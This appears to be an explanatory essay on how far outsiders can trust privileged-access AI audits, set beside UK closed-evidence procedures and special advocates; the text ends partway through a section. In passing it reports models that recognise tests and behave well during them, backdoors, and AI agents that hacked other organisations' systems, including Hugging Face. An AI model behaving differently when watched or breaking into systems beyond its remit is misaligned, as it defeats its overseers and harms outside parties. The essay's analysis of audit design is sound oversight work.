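# What outsiders can trust when only vetted evaluators see inside an AI company

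## Who gets to see inside an AI company, and what do outsiders want to check?

In a third-party AI audit, people who do not work for an AI company examine the company or one of its models. Some audits require little more than a subscription, because the auditor types questions into the public product and studies the answers. Others use material that the company keeps private, such as training data, internal test results, staff interviews, and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). Only a few approved people see that material, so everyone else has to decide how far to believe what those people report.

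Such an audit involves three parties. The developer builds the model and makes safety claims about it, which are specific statements that somebody could confirm or refute, such as that a certain release went through a certain review. A privileged-access evaluator is an outside person or body that the developer allows to see non-public information in order to assess those claims. One who works inside the company for weeks or months is an embedded evaluator. The outsiders are people and organisations that have an interest in the conclusion but are not allowed to see the evidence, including regulators, customers, insurers, other researchers and people affected by the model's behaviour. Some outsiders may see more than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company's board should receive the full audit report, that regulators should also receive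 it in some cases, and that the public should get a summary. Whether a regulator is an outsider can therefore vary from one audit to another.

AI developers decide which outsiders get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Access of that depth is new. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those who had more usually worked under confidential contracts.

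### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds, which later authors have largely kept. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff.

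Querying a model can show that it has a dangerous ability, for example if it writes working code for a cyberattack. But querying is much worse at showing that an ability is absent, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

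Access to a model's internals helps with some of this. Fine-tuning can bring out a harmful ability that doesn't appear in ordinary use. A newer worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, because a model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognised the test.

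How much it helps an auditor to see a model's internals depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, how much of the target model they could see and how many queries they could make. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. This is roughly what one would expect, since the gap is a property of the outputs. In another task, the developer cheated by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Performance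 improved only as auditors saw more of the model.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to a single internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. The tasks used toy classifiers and benchmark lies, so the figures should not be applied to real audits. Still, they suggest that an evaluator's white-box access is less reassuring than it sounds.

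Outsiders cannot learn some facts by testing the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, a safeguard against help with such weapons, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Outsiders could not have discovered this by querying the public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators with inside access can examine training data to see which dangerous subjects a model has had the chance to learn, and can ask staff whether people follow the written policy.

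The time evaluators get also matters, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate dimension of access. The paper notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

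### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outsiders mostly want to know how much confidence an evaluation's result deserves. They can't learn this directly from a list of access rights, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express it. The levels differ mainly in how much the evaluator takes on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit can detect | What it cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
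|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
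| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools themselves; collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

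In the paper's sample conclusions, an evaluator at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator at AAL-2 might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

In January 2026 the authors thought only AAL-1 was feasible immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being, and their 2027 dates assume that large investments begin soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*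 (2026) describes a later access agreement under which six evaluators are to spend four months inside OpenAI. In length and reach, that looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

At both of the lower levels, the evaluator assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An outsider who doubts that assumption can take little reassurance from the evaluator's reputation, because the evaluator's conclusion depends on the same assumption.

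### Why the evidence stays secret

Companies and evaluators have four main reasons to keep audit evidence from the public, and they cover different kinds of information.

One reason to restrict access is the risk of misuse. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors". This includes detailed accounts of how a model might help someone build a weapon, prompts that get past the safeguards, and the thresholds that trigger filters. It can also include records of internal tests, which may contain information about specific pathogens, as Charnock and colleagues note.

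Commercial value is the broadest reason for withholding information. Anthropic's example is "compute or training information", where compute means the processing power a company uses. This reason also covers the make-up of the training data, the methods for selecting it and the design of the software around the model, since a competitor could copy them. But an evaluator needs compute records to rule out an undisclosed training run. Protecting a legitimate trade secret can therefore hide the best evidence that an audit was complete, and outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has invoked this reason fairly.

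Protecting the model's weights is a narrower reason to restrict access. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The company therefore also has reason to protect descriptions of its security systems and some data that looks harmless. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out parts of its architecture, and that activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) might in extreme cases allow someone to reconstruct weights. Evaluators can often work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Weight security is therefore a reason to limit how evaluators examine a model, but a much weaker reason to withhold what they find.

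Evaluators have their own reason to keep test questions and answer keys secret from the developer as well as the public. If these leak into training data, a later model may score well simply because it was trained on the answers, a problem known as contamination. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue for this reason that evaluators need privacy too. This secrecy means that an outsider often cannot rerun the test.

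None of these reasons would usually seem to justify hiding how long an evaluator had, who paid, or which requests the company refused. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for openness about methods, findings, the nature of the access and the wider terms of the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues are a little more cautious, and think details of an audit's scope would often be unsuitable for publication, but that readers need to know who did the work, when, why and how.

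### Four checks

Outsiders can easily check some of what AI systems produce. Tech Policy Press, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The results included machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes because no other evidence is needed. Safety findings can rarely be checked this way. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and notes that outside the labs there was "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

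An outsider who reads an audit report would want to check four things:

- Access: did the evaluator see what it says it saw?
- Reporting: do the findings in the report match the evidence?
- Inference: does the conclusion follow from the findings?
- Omission: did anyone leave out something material?

To judge an evaluator's access, readers need a list of what the evaluator saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a risk report by Anthropic, provides one. The evidence included a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can compare such a list with the company's own account. They also want to check whether the model the evaluator tested is the one customers use.

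Reporting is harder to check because checking it requires the transcripts and records. Sometimes even the evaluator lacks them. Charnock and colleagues note that in one case METR relied on an attestation (a formal statement that something is true) from OpenAI, which said that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Outsiders can do the most to check an evaluator's inferences, provided the evaluator sets out its reasoning. The typical mistake is to apply a sound finding too broadly. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that are right about a company's flagship product but miss a riskier model used elsewhere in the company, or that test a configuration the company changes a week later. Outsiders can spot this mistake without secret evidence if the evaluator states clearly what it examined.

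A published report may lack relevant information because the company redacted it before publication or because the company never showed it to the evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, and METR cannot vouch for documents it never saw.

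A report can pass one check and leave readers unable to make another. In August 2026 three researchers published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. A reader can reasonably pass the report on access, because the researchers put their names to it and the limits are so plain. But OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, and a reader without the full text cannot tell whether a missing passage would have changed their understanding of the incident.

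Courts that hear secret evidence face the same difficulty. A person may have to live with a decision based on material that only the judge, the other side and a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, have seen. Judges have had to decide what that person must still be told, which is at least a summary or "gist", and their rulings record what happens when someone else checks the evidence.

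## How much must a court tell someone who may not see the evidence?

English law sets a minimum for some of these cases. When the state severely restricts a person's life on the strength of secret evidence, it must tell that person enough about the allegations to answer them, or lift the restrictions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set this rule in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent) v AF (Appellant) (FC)* (2009), known as *AF (No 3)*. Judges took more than a decade to arrive at the rule. They have since disagreed about who can claim it, and many people who face secret evidence cannot.

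### The Canadian model

Britain took the idea of special advocates from Canada, at the prompting of the European Court of Human Rights. *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) concerned a man Britain wanted to deport on national security grounds. The court accepted that governments sometimes have to rely on confidential material, but it would not let them avoid court control just by saying that terrorism was involved. It described a Canadian procedure as an example of a better method. A judge heard all the evidence in private, and the individual received a summary of the case. When the secret evidence came up, he and his lawyer left the room, and a security-cleared lawyer took their place and cross-examined the witnesses. The court thought such techniques could protect intelligence sources and still give the individual "a substantial measure of procedural justice".

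Parliament set up something similar in the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997. The commission (SIAC) heard appeals against deportation in national security cases, and a special advocate could act for the appellant in the closed sessions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, SIAC also heard appeals from foreign terrorism suspects whom the government had detained without trial. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that this detention was incompatible with human rights, and Parliament replaced it with control orders, which could also apply to British citizens. The most severe orders came close to house arrest. The minister had to consider a control order necessary to protect the public, but needed only reasonable grounds to suspect that the person had been involved in terrorism.

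Closed procedures then spread well beyond cases involving terrorism suspects. The High Court's *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026) explains that the Justice and Security Act 2013 made them available in any civil proceedings in the High Court and the courts above it.

### The steps of a closed material procedure

One example is the High Court case *C3, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2026). C3, a British woman in a camp in north-east Syria with three of her children, challenged the Foreign Secretary's refusal to help them return to Britain. The government refused on national security grounds, and some of its evidence was secret.

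The government first needs the court's permission to use closed material. In C3's case the judge gave permission on 25 September 2025, with both sides' consent. A minister who wants this permission must notify the Attorney General, the government's senior law officer, who can appoint a special advocate for the excluded person. Until a special advocate has been appointed, the minister cannot rely on closed material at any hearing the other side has been notified of.

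The government then serves its evidence in two parts: open material, which goes to everyone, including the person and their ordinary lawyers, and closed material, which goes only to the court and the special advocate. Before the closed material arrives, the special advocate can talk freely with the person, but neither knows what it will contain, so the person can only guess what might be useful. Afterwards, the special advocate needs the court's permission to talk to the person. C3's special advocates received the closed material under an order of 4 November 2025.

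The special advocate can then argue that some of the closed material should be open. The government must justify the secrecy, and the special advocate can question its witnesses about it. In control order cases, though, the judge had to withhold anything whose disclosure would harm the public interest. The judge also had to consider a summary of the withheld material, but the summary could not contain anything harmful either.

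The government won most of these disputes over disclosure because of the principles that judges applied, which the special advocates described in *AF (No 3)*, probably for the first time in public. Judges did not weigh the harm of disclosure against the harm to a fair hearing. The fact that a document helped the suspect was not a reason to disclose it. Judges assumed that anything the suspect learned would reach the whole world, and they treated a disclosure as harmful even if it only strengthened a suspicion he already had, such as that someone was tapping his phone.

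Some disclosure comes about by agreement. In a case about an Afghanistan inquiry, the government and the special advocates had agreed on some disclosure before an August 2026 ruling, according to Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure*. The judge refused to order more, holding that under the 2013 Act a court cannot order disclosure that it thinks would damage national security.

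The main hearing also has an open and a closed part. In the closed part, the person and their lawyers leave, and the special advocate cross-examines witnesses and makes submissions on the person's behalf. Mr Justice Ouseley, who heard several control order cases, said that special advocates can usually test how reliable the evidence is, point out contradictions and suggest innocent explanations, and the special advocates in *AF (No 3)* agreed. They can't supply facts that only the client knows. If the closed evidence is a report of a suspicious meeting, the special advocate can ask whether the informant was in a position to see it, but only the client can say that the other man was there to sell him a car.

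At the end of a case, the judge writes an open judgment for everyone and, where necessary, a closed one for the government and the special advocates. A ruling on disclosure can also be split this way. In December 2025 the judge heard open and closed arguments about how much C3 should be told, and on 12 January 2026 gave an open judgment with a closed one alongside it, a month before the full hearing was due.

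### How judges arrived at a minimum

None of these steps guarantees that the excluded person learns anything useful. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MB* (2007), the trial judge had found that the case against MB lay entirely in the closed material and the open case was only a bare assertion. The House of Lords heard MB's appeal together with AF's. AF did not know the essence of the case against him either, but the judge in his case thought the special advocates had given him enough protection.

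The five Law Lords split. Lord Bingham thought that fairness included "a core, irreducible minimum of procedural protection" and that neither man had received it. Lord Hoffmann thought that special advocates were always a sufficient safeguard. The other three thought that a hearing on closed evidence would usually be fair, but in rare cases would not. In those cases, Baroness Hale said, the court should refuse permission to withhold the material, and the minister would then have to disclose it or stop relying on it. If the case depended on that material, the control order would fall. She remarked that authorities in other countries, when pushed, had found that they could disclose more than they first thought.

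The lower courts disagreed about what this meant. Mr Justice Mitting concluded that a controlled person had to know the gist of the case against him, except perhaps where he could have no conceivable answer to it. Mr Justice Silber concluded that no minimum applied in every case. The Court of Appeal sided with Silber by two to one. The majority said that if there was a minimum, telling someone as little as AF had been told, "which is very little indeed", could meet it.

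In February 2009 the Strasbourg court decided *A and others v United Kingdom*, a case brought by 11 of the men detained after the 2001 attacks. Until then it had not ruled, in *Chahal* or later, on whether special advocates made a hearing fair. It held that they could help a great deal, but could not do so "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to instruct them.

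The court said a detainee could challenge the case against him if the government had disclosed most of the evidence and that evidence played the main part in the decision. He might also be able to do so when nearly all the evidence stayed secret, provided the allegations were specific. For example, if he was accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he could answer with an alibi, or with another reason for being there, without knowing who had reported him. But a hearing was unfair if the disclosed material consisted purely of general assertions and the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material.

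The Strasbourg court then applied this to the individual detainees. Five of them had been told enough, because the open case against them included details such as the purchase of particular telecommunications equipment and meetings with named suspects on given dates. Of the four who had not been told enough, two knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but not what evidence linked the money to terrorism. The open case against the other two, the third and fifth applicants, consisted mainly of general claims that they belonged to extremist groups linked to al-Qaeda. The court found the third applicant's hearing unfair even though SIAC had said that the closed material about him could not have an innocent explanation.

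*AF (No 3)* followed in June 2009. Nine Law Lords heard the appeals of AF and two other men, AN and AE. The open case against AF was that he had links with certain extremists, and he had shown that his links with those named were innocent. The most serious open allegation against AE was that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain, but it included no place or date that he could dispute.

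All nine judges allowed the appeals. Lord Phillips, in the leading opinion, held that a controlled person must receive "sufficient information about the allegations against him to enable him to give effective instructions". The hearing can then be fair even if he never learns the details or sources of the evidence. But if he has only general assertions to answer, and the case rests solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is.

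A controlled person is entitled to much less information than a defendant in a criminal trial. Lord Brown pointed out that a criminal court should not convict someone solely or decisively on anonymous statements, whereas a controlled person may never learn who accused him, or even what the witness said. The court only has to tell him the substance of the essential allegation. How specific that must be depends on the case. Lord Hope thought the standard was fairly high and that "detail must be met with detail".

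Sometimes the government cannot state an allegation without revealing its source. If only one informer was at a meeting, the date of the meeting may identify him. Lord Brown accepted that national security might then have to give way. In practice, as Baroness Hale had described in *MB*, the minister can choose between disclosing more and losing the order. Either can be embarrassing. UKSC Blog observed that people will ask a minister who discloses more why he did not do so earlier, and one who drops the order whether he ever needed it.

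### What if disclosure would make no difference?

The government had a serious argument against a fixed minimum. The purpose of a hearing is to reach the right result, and a control order required only reasonable suspicion. In some cases the closed evidence would be so strong that nothing the suspect said could remove that suspicion. Disclosure would then damage national security without changing the result. Lord Brown had suggested in *MB* that a hearing might be fair without disclosure if the judge felt "quite sure" that no challenge could have succeeded. The judge who reconsidered AF's own case in 2008 was sure that no challenge to one part of the evidence could have succeeded.

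Lord Justice Sedley, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought it "seductively easy" to feel sure of a case after hearing one side. Most practising lawyers, he said, had called a respectable witness whose evidence seemed cast-iron and then watched ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination destroy it. He concluded that "you can never know" what difference disclosure would have made.

Lord Hoffmann replied that lawyers remember such cases because they are rare, and that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is. He added that no procedure removes all risk of error, and that a system that freed a thousand guilty men to avoid convicting one innocent man might fail to protect the public. This is reasonable for trials in general, but lawyers' sense of how often a strong case collapses comes mainly from trials in which both sides know the evidence. When the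 suspect never hears the allegation, he can't refute it and the mistake may never come to light, so experience of closed hearings can't show that such mistakes are rare.

Lord Phillips largely agreed with the government that experienced judges and dedicated special advocates could have applied the "makes no difference" principle without much risk of injustice. But he saw strong policy reasons for a fixed rule. Reasonable suspicion can rest on overwhelming evidence, but it can also rest on a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up, and he thought it unsatisfactory to rely on a judge to tell these apart. The suspect, his family and his friends would also resent an unexplained penalty. And the wider public, he said, needed to see that justice was done "rather than being asked to take it on trust", a reason that applies even if the judge is always right.

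The Strasbourg court's judgment settled the matter. Its judges had not seen the closed material, so the fairness of a hearing could hardly depend on how strong that material was. The House of Lords also declined to look at it.

Lord Hoffmann agreed to allow the appeals "with very considerable regret". He thought the Strasbourg decision was wrong and feared that it might destroy the system of control orders. But the United Kingdom had a treaty obligation to accept the Strasbourg court's decisions, and he saw no advantage in breaking it. Lord Rodger wrote only a few lines, ending "Strasbourg has spoken, the case is closed". Other judges were happier with the result. Lord Scott thought that English common law would have led to it even without the Strasbourg decision. Baroness Hale admitted that she had been "far too sanguine" in *MB* about what special advocates could do.

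### Where the duty stops

A person claiming the minimum disclosure must usually show that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies and that the case is serious enough and of the right kind. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing when a court decides someone's "civil rights and obligations". Judges have extended the duty to disclose this minimum from control orders to certain financial measures. In *Bank Mellat (No 4)* (2015), the Court of Appeal applied it to restrictions on an Iranian bank because their effects were so severe.

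The High Court's *Amanat Ullah, R (on the application of) v National Crime Agency* (2023) took this a little further. Ullah, a Pakistani man, says British forces captured him in Baghdad in 2004. He was then held in American custody without charge until 2014. He sued the British government over his treatment and settled for a substantial sum, which went to his solicitors. By then the US Treasury had listed his name as an alias of a commander in the militant group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, which Ullah says is a case of mistaken identity. Passing the money on to him might have been a crime, so his solicitors asked the National Crime Agency for consent, and it refused.

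The government argued that the duty did not apply because Ullah was living freely in Pakistan and the agency's decision concerned the solicitors' request. Mr Justice Jay rejected this argument as putting form over substance, since the refusal had much the same effect as an order freezing Ullah's assets.

The judge also held that Ullah had not been told enough, even though the open case against him was fairly specific. It named the organisation, gave a rank and a region, and put him there in 2016. The judge found that Ullah could still offer only a general denial. What else Ullah should learn, and the judge's reasons, are set out in a closed judgment, so outsiders cannot tell what was missing.

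In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), however, the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance was not entitled to the minimum disclosure. Mr Justice Jay explained in *Ullah* that Tariq had chosen to bring a claim against the government, while in Ullah's case the state had taken action that restricted his rights. By the same reasoning, Ullah would not have been entitled to the minimum in his earlier claim for damages, and could have lost a claim about his own alleged torture without ever knowing the gist of the evidence.

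The duty doesn't cover every intrusion by the police either. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to search warrants, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police*. A search is short and doesn't change the person's legal position unless a prosecution follows, and then the full protections of a criminal trial apply. In March 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain extended that refusal to the case of Fahad Ansari, a solicitor whose clients include Hamas. Police had stopped him on his way back from a family holiday and copied the contents of his phone.

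Ansari's case also raised whether a court could order less than the minimum disclosure. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) describes earlier decisions that had left room for an intermediate standard. Mr Justice Chamberlain rejected the idea because anything less than the minimum would, by definition, leave the person unable to mount an effective challenge. Disclosure would then damage national security without giving the person a fair hearing.

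This argument works if a gist serves only to let someone fight the case. But in Lord Phillips's view, a partial explanation might still reduce resentment and help the public trust the result. It might also jog a client's memory. Still, a fixed line has a practical advantage, because a judge is badly placed to decide how much damage to national security to accept for a half-fair hearing. According to *Fahad Ansari goes to Court of Appeal* (2026) by CAGE, a campaign group critical of the ruling, the judge refused permission to appeal in April 2026.

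Judges have some discretion over what the minimum contains. In *Ullah*, Mr Justice Jay said that it had "both an epicentre and a periphery". The person must always receive the core, but for details nearer the periphery, a judge may weigh how useful each would be to the person against the risk of revealing it.

The largest gap in the duty arises where Article 6 does not apply, which is why C3 lost her argument for more disclosure. The Strasbourg court treats some public decisions, including those on tax and the expulsion of foreigners, as outside Article 6 even when they gravely affect family life. Mr Justice Jay held that the decision whether to help a citizen abroad was of the same kind. He accepted that the consequences for C3's family were "immense", and said that if Article 6 had applied, the case would have been at the top end of the spectrum and he would have ordered more disclosure.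 He also noted that the special advocates were doing an excellent job but were hampered by the lack of instructions from C3.

The duty also doesn't cover deportation on national security grounds, as Lord Brown noted in *AF (No 3)*. He reasoned that Article 6 does not apply to such cases, and that the dispute in an earlier case before him was about how another state would treat the deportee. So the minimum doesn't protect people in the kind of case for which Britain first introduced special advocates.

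Hooper, in *A core irreducible minimum?*, argues that judges have applied the duty inconsistently, so that it is often missing when a litigant's circumstances are most serious. Later cases give her argument considerable support. A man who cannot access his settlement money is entitled to a gist, but a mother who cannot get her children out of a Syrian camp is not. Judges do follow a principle, looking at the type of right and what the state has done to the person, but it is a poor guide to how much that person stands to lose.

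Some people have had no disclosure at all. Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing the Afghan data leak* (2025) describes an appeal over the relocation of people put at risk by a leak of British government data. Special advocates argued the case for appellants who did not know the appeal was happening. The Court of Appeal gave a closed judgment in July 2025 and published an open version that October, which is how the appellants found out. They have since appealed to the UK Supreme Court.

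### Canada's incompressible minimum

Canada has also decided that special advocates are no substitute for telling people the case against them. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), which Lord Hope cited in *AF (No 3)*, its Supreme Court held that a person whose liberty is in jeopardy must know the case they have to answer. The ruling concerned security certificates, which ministers use to remove non-citizens they consider dangerous. The law at the time had no special advocates, and Canada's parliament added them in 2008, partly on the British model.

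The Canadian court reviewed the new system in *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v Harkat* (2014), the case of an Algerian man named in a certificate. It upheld the system but ruled that the named person must receive an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure: the essence of the information and evidence against him, so that he can meaningfully instruct his own lawyer and guide the special advocates. If ministers cannot safely reveal that much, they must withdraw the evidence, even if the case then collapses. The court found that Harkat had been told enough and upheld the certificate against him.

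This test is very close in content to the one in *AF (No 3)* and gives ministers the same choice. The two countries differ more in who can rely on such a test. A Canadian security certificate is a step towards removal from the country, so the Canadian minimum covers people facing removal, whom the British minimum leaves out.

### A gist for a grieving family

In all these cases, someone has a dispute with the state. Other people may have a strong interest in secret evidence but no decision of their own to challenge. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025), decided in December, concerned such a family.

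Gunmen killed 25-year-old Liam Paul Thompson in a taxi in Belfast in April 1994. They had come through a hole in a peace line, one of the barriers between the city's Catholic and Protestant districts. Residents said they had warned the authorities about the hole that day, and Thompson's family suspected the police had colluded with the killers. An inquest opened in 1995 and was still unfinished in 2024, when a new law was about to stop it. One question for the coroner, Louisa Fee, was whether anyone in the security forces had passed information to the killers.

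The government claimed public interest immunity over the relevant police and military files. Unlike in a closed material procedure, if the claim succeeds, nobody can use the documents as evidence, not even the coroner, and an inquest has no closed hearing in which to consider them. Fee accepted the claim but decided to publish a short gist of one folder. The chief constable of the Northern Ireland police accepted a revised version, but the Northern Ireland Secretary went to court, arguing that even a gist would breach the policy of neither confirming nor denying the use of informers. Two courts in Belfast supported the coroner.

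The Supreme Court unanimously overruled them. It held that a gist takes the place of the documents as evidence and must pass the same test, which is whether the public interest in disclosing it outweighs the harm. The coroner had to accept the minister's assessment of the extent of the harm unless it was irrational or had no evidence to support it. In weighing the benefit, the court found that both gists were too abstract for her to base any finding on, and that by then she had no prospect of finishing the inquest before the deadline. It decided that neither gist should be published.

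The minister won, although the government's evidence was unimpressive. A Security Service officer swore a statement about the damage that the revised gist would do, but he had not seen the folder that the gist summarised, and his reasons were theoretical and general. The UK Supreme Court warned that such evidence could become "purely formulaic", and the minister conceded that the statement should have said more.

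Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, object that the ruling leaves courts little to do except approve ministers' decisions. They also say the court never explains how such a vague document could endanger national security. (Two of the three sit on the board of the organisation that represented Thompson's brother.) The policy on informers suggests an explanation, because even a vague gist might reveal whether an informer was involved. Their complaint about deference is harder to dismiss, because a judge who must accept the minister's view of the harm has only the other side of the balance left to decide.

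In *AF (No 3)*, the open case was too general to be of use, so the government had to say more or give up its order. The gists in the Thompson inquest were also too general to be of use, and partly for that reason the family received nothing. AF could challenge the order, and the minister could not keep it in place without a fair hearing. The Thompsons had no such leverage, and neither do most people who read a published AI audit. The Supreme Court suggested that a statutory inquiry could still examine all the evidence, using closed procedures where necessary.

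## Where have special advocates failed?

Much of the evidence against the system comes from special advocates themselves. In 2004 Ian Macdonald, a senior barrister, resigned as a special advocate because he thought the role gave false legitimacy to detention without trial. Some detainees didn't trust the system either. The High Court recalled in *Al-Libi* that the law officers who appointed the special advocates were also the chief legal advisers to the ministers behind the detentions, and that some appellants refused to take any part.

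After a committee of MPs held an inquiry in 2004 and 2005, excluded people could choose their advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and the government set up a Special Advocates' Support Office. Neither change affected the rule that stops special advocates from talking freely to the people they represent.

### Advocates who cannot consult their client

Burnton (2008) explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* that the rule in control order cases barred special advocates from discussing the case with anyone, not only the client, unless the court allowed it. AF was under a 14-hour curfew, and the government did not argue that the open material gave reasonable grounds to suspect him. His special advocates had to answer the whole case without asking him about any of it.

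In February 2010 three special advocates described the effects to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a session reproduced in *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010). One of them, Thomas de la Mare, said that even routine letters to the client's ordinary lawyers needed approval and were often out of date by the time they got it. Closed evidence might also show that a competent lawyer should fight the case differently, but the special advocate could pass on that advice only by revealing it to the opposing side first.

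Lord Carlile, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, had concluded that better training and closer cooperation should resolve such concerns. When the committee asked about this, Angus McCullough, another of the three, replied that the problem was "hardwired into the current rules". He pointed out that Canada had studied the British system and then let its special advocates discuss open matters with the person's own lawyers.

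The rule also affects settlements. Sir Duncan Ouseley, who had heard AF's case as a judge, later reviewed the 2013 Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He found that almost all the damages claims had settled, and that the government kept special advocates out of the mediation. Claimants therefore had to judge an offer without help from the only person on their side who had seen the closed evidence. Special advocates also told him that the government quite often blocked their messages for revealing something about the strength of the closed case, and was more likely to block optimistic ones.

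Ouseley recommended that special advocates should be able to attend mediation and speak privately to the government's team. The government refused. Its reply, the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024), argued that mediation dealt mainly with open matters and that special advocates might reveal secrets by accident. Ouseley had already considered both points. He noted that the government knows how strong its case is when it makes an offer, even if nobody mentions the closed evidence. He had also seen nothing to suggest that special advocates gave secrets away by a gesture or expression in open hearings, which they attend alongside the claimant's lawyers.

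The government did agree to put two informal arrangements into the court rules or guidance. One lets the two sides agree on a message without going to court. The other has a government team outside the litigation clear confidential messages, so the opposing lawyers don't read them. Both should save time, but neither lets a special advocate ask the client about a secret allegation.

### No witnesses of their own

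By 2010 the rules allowed special advocates to call evidence. When the committee asked whether this had made any difference, McCullough answered "a resounding no", because he knew of no special advocate who had ever been in a position to do it. This is partly because the communication rule covers everyone, so a special advocate can't show an intelligence report to a retired officer and ask whether it is plausible.

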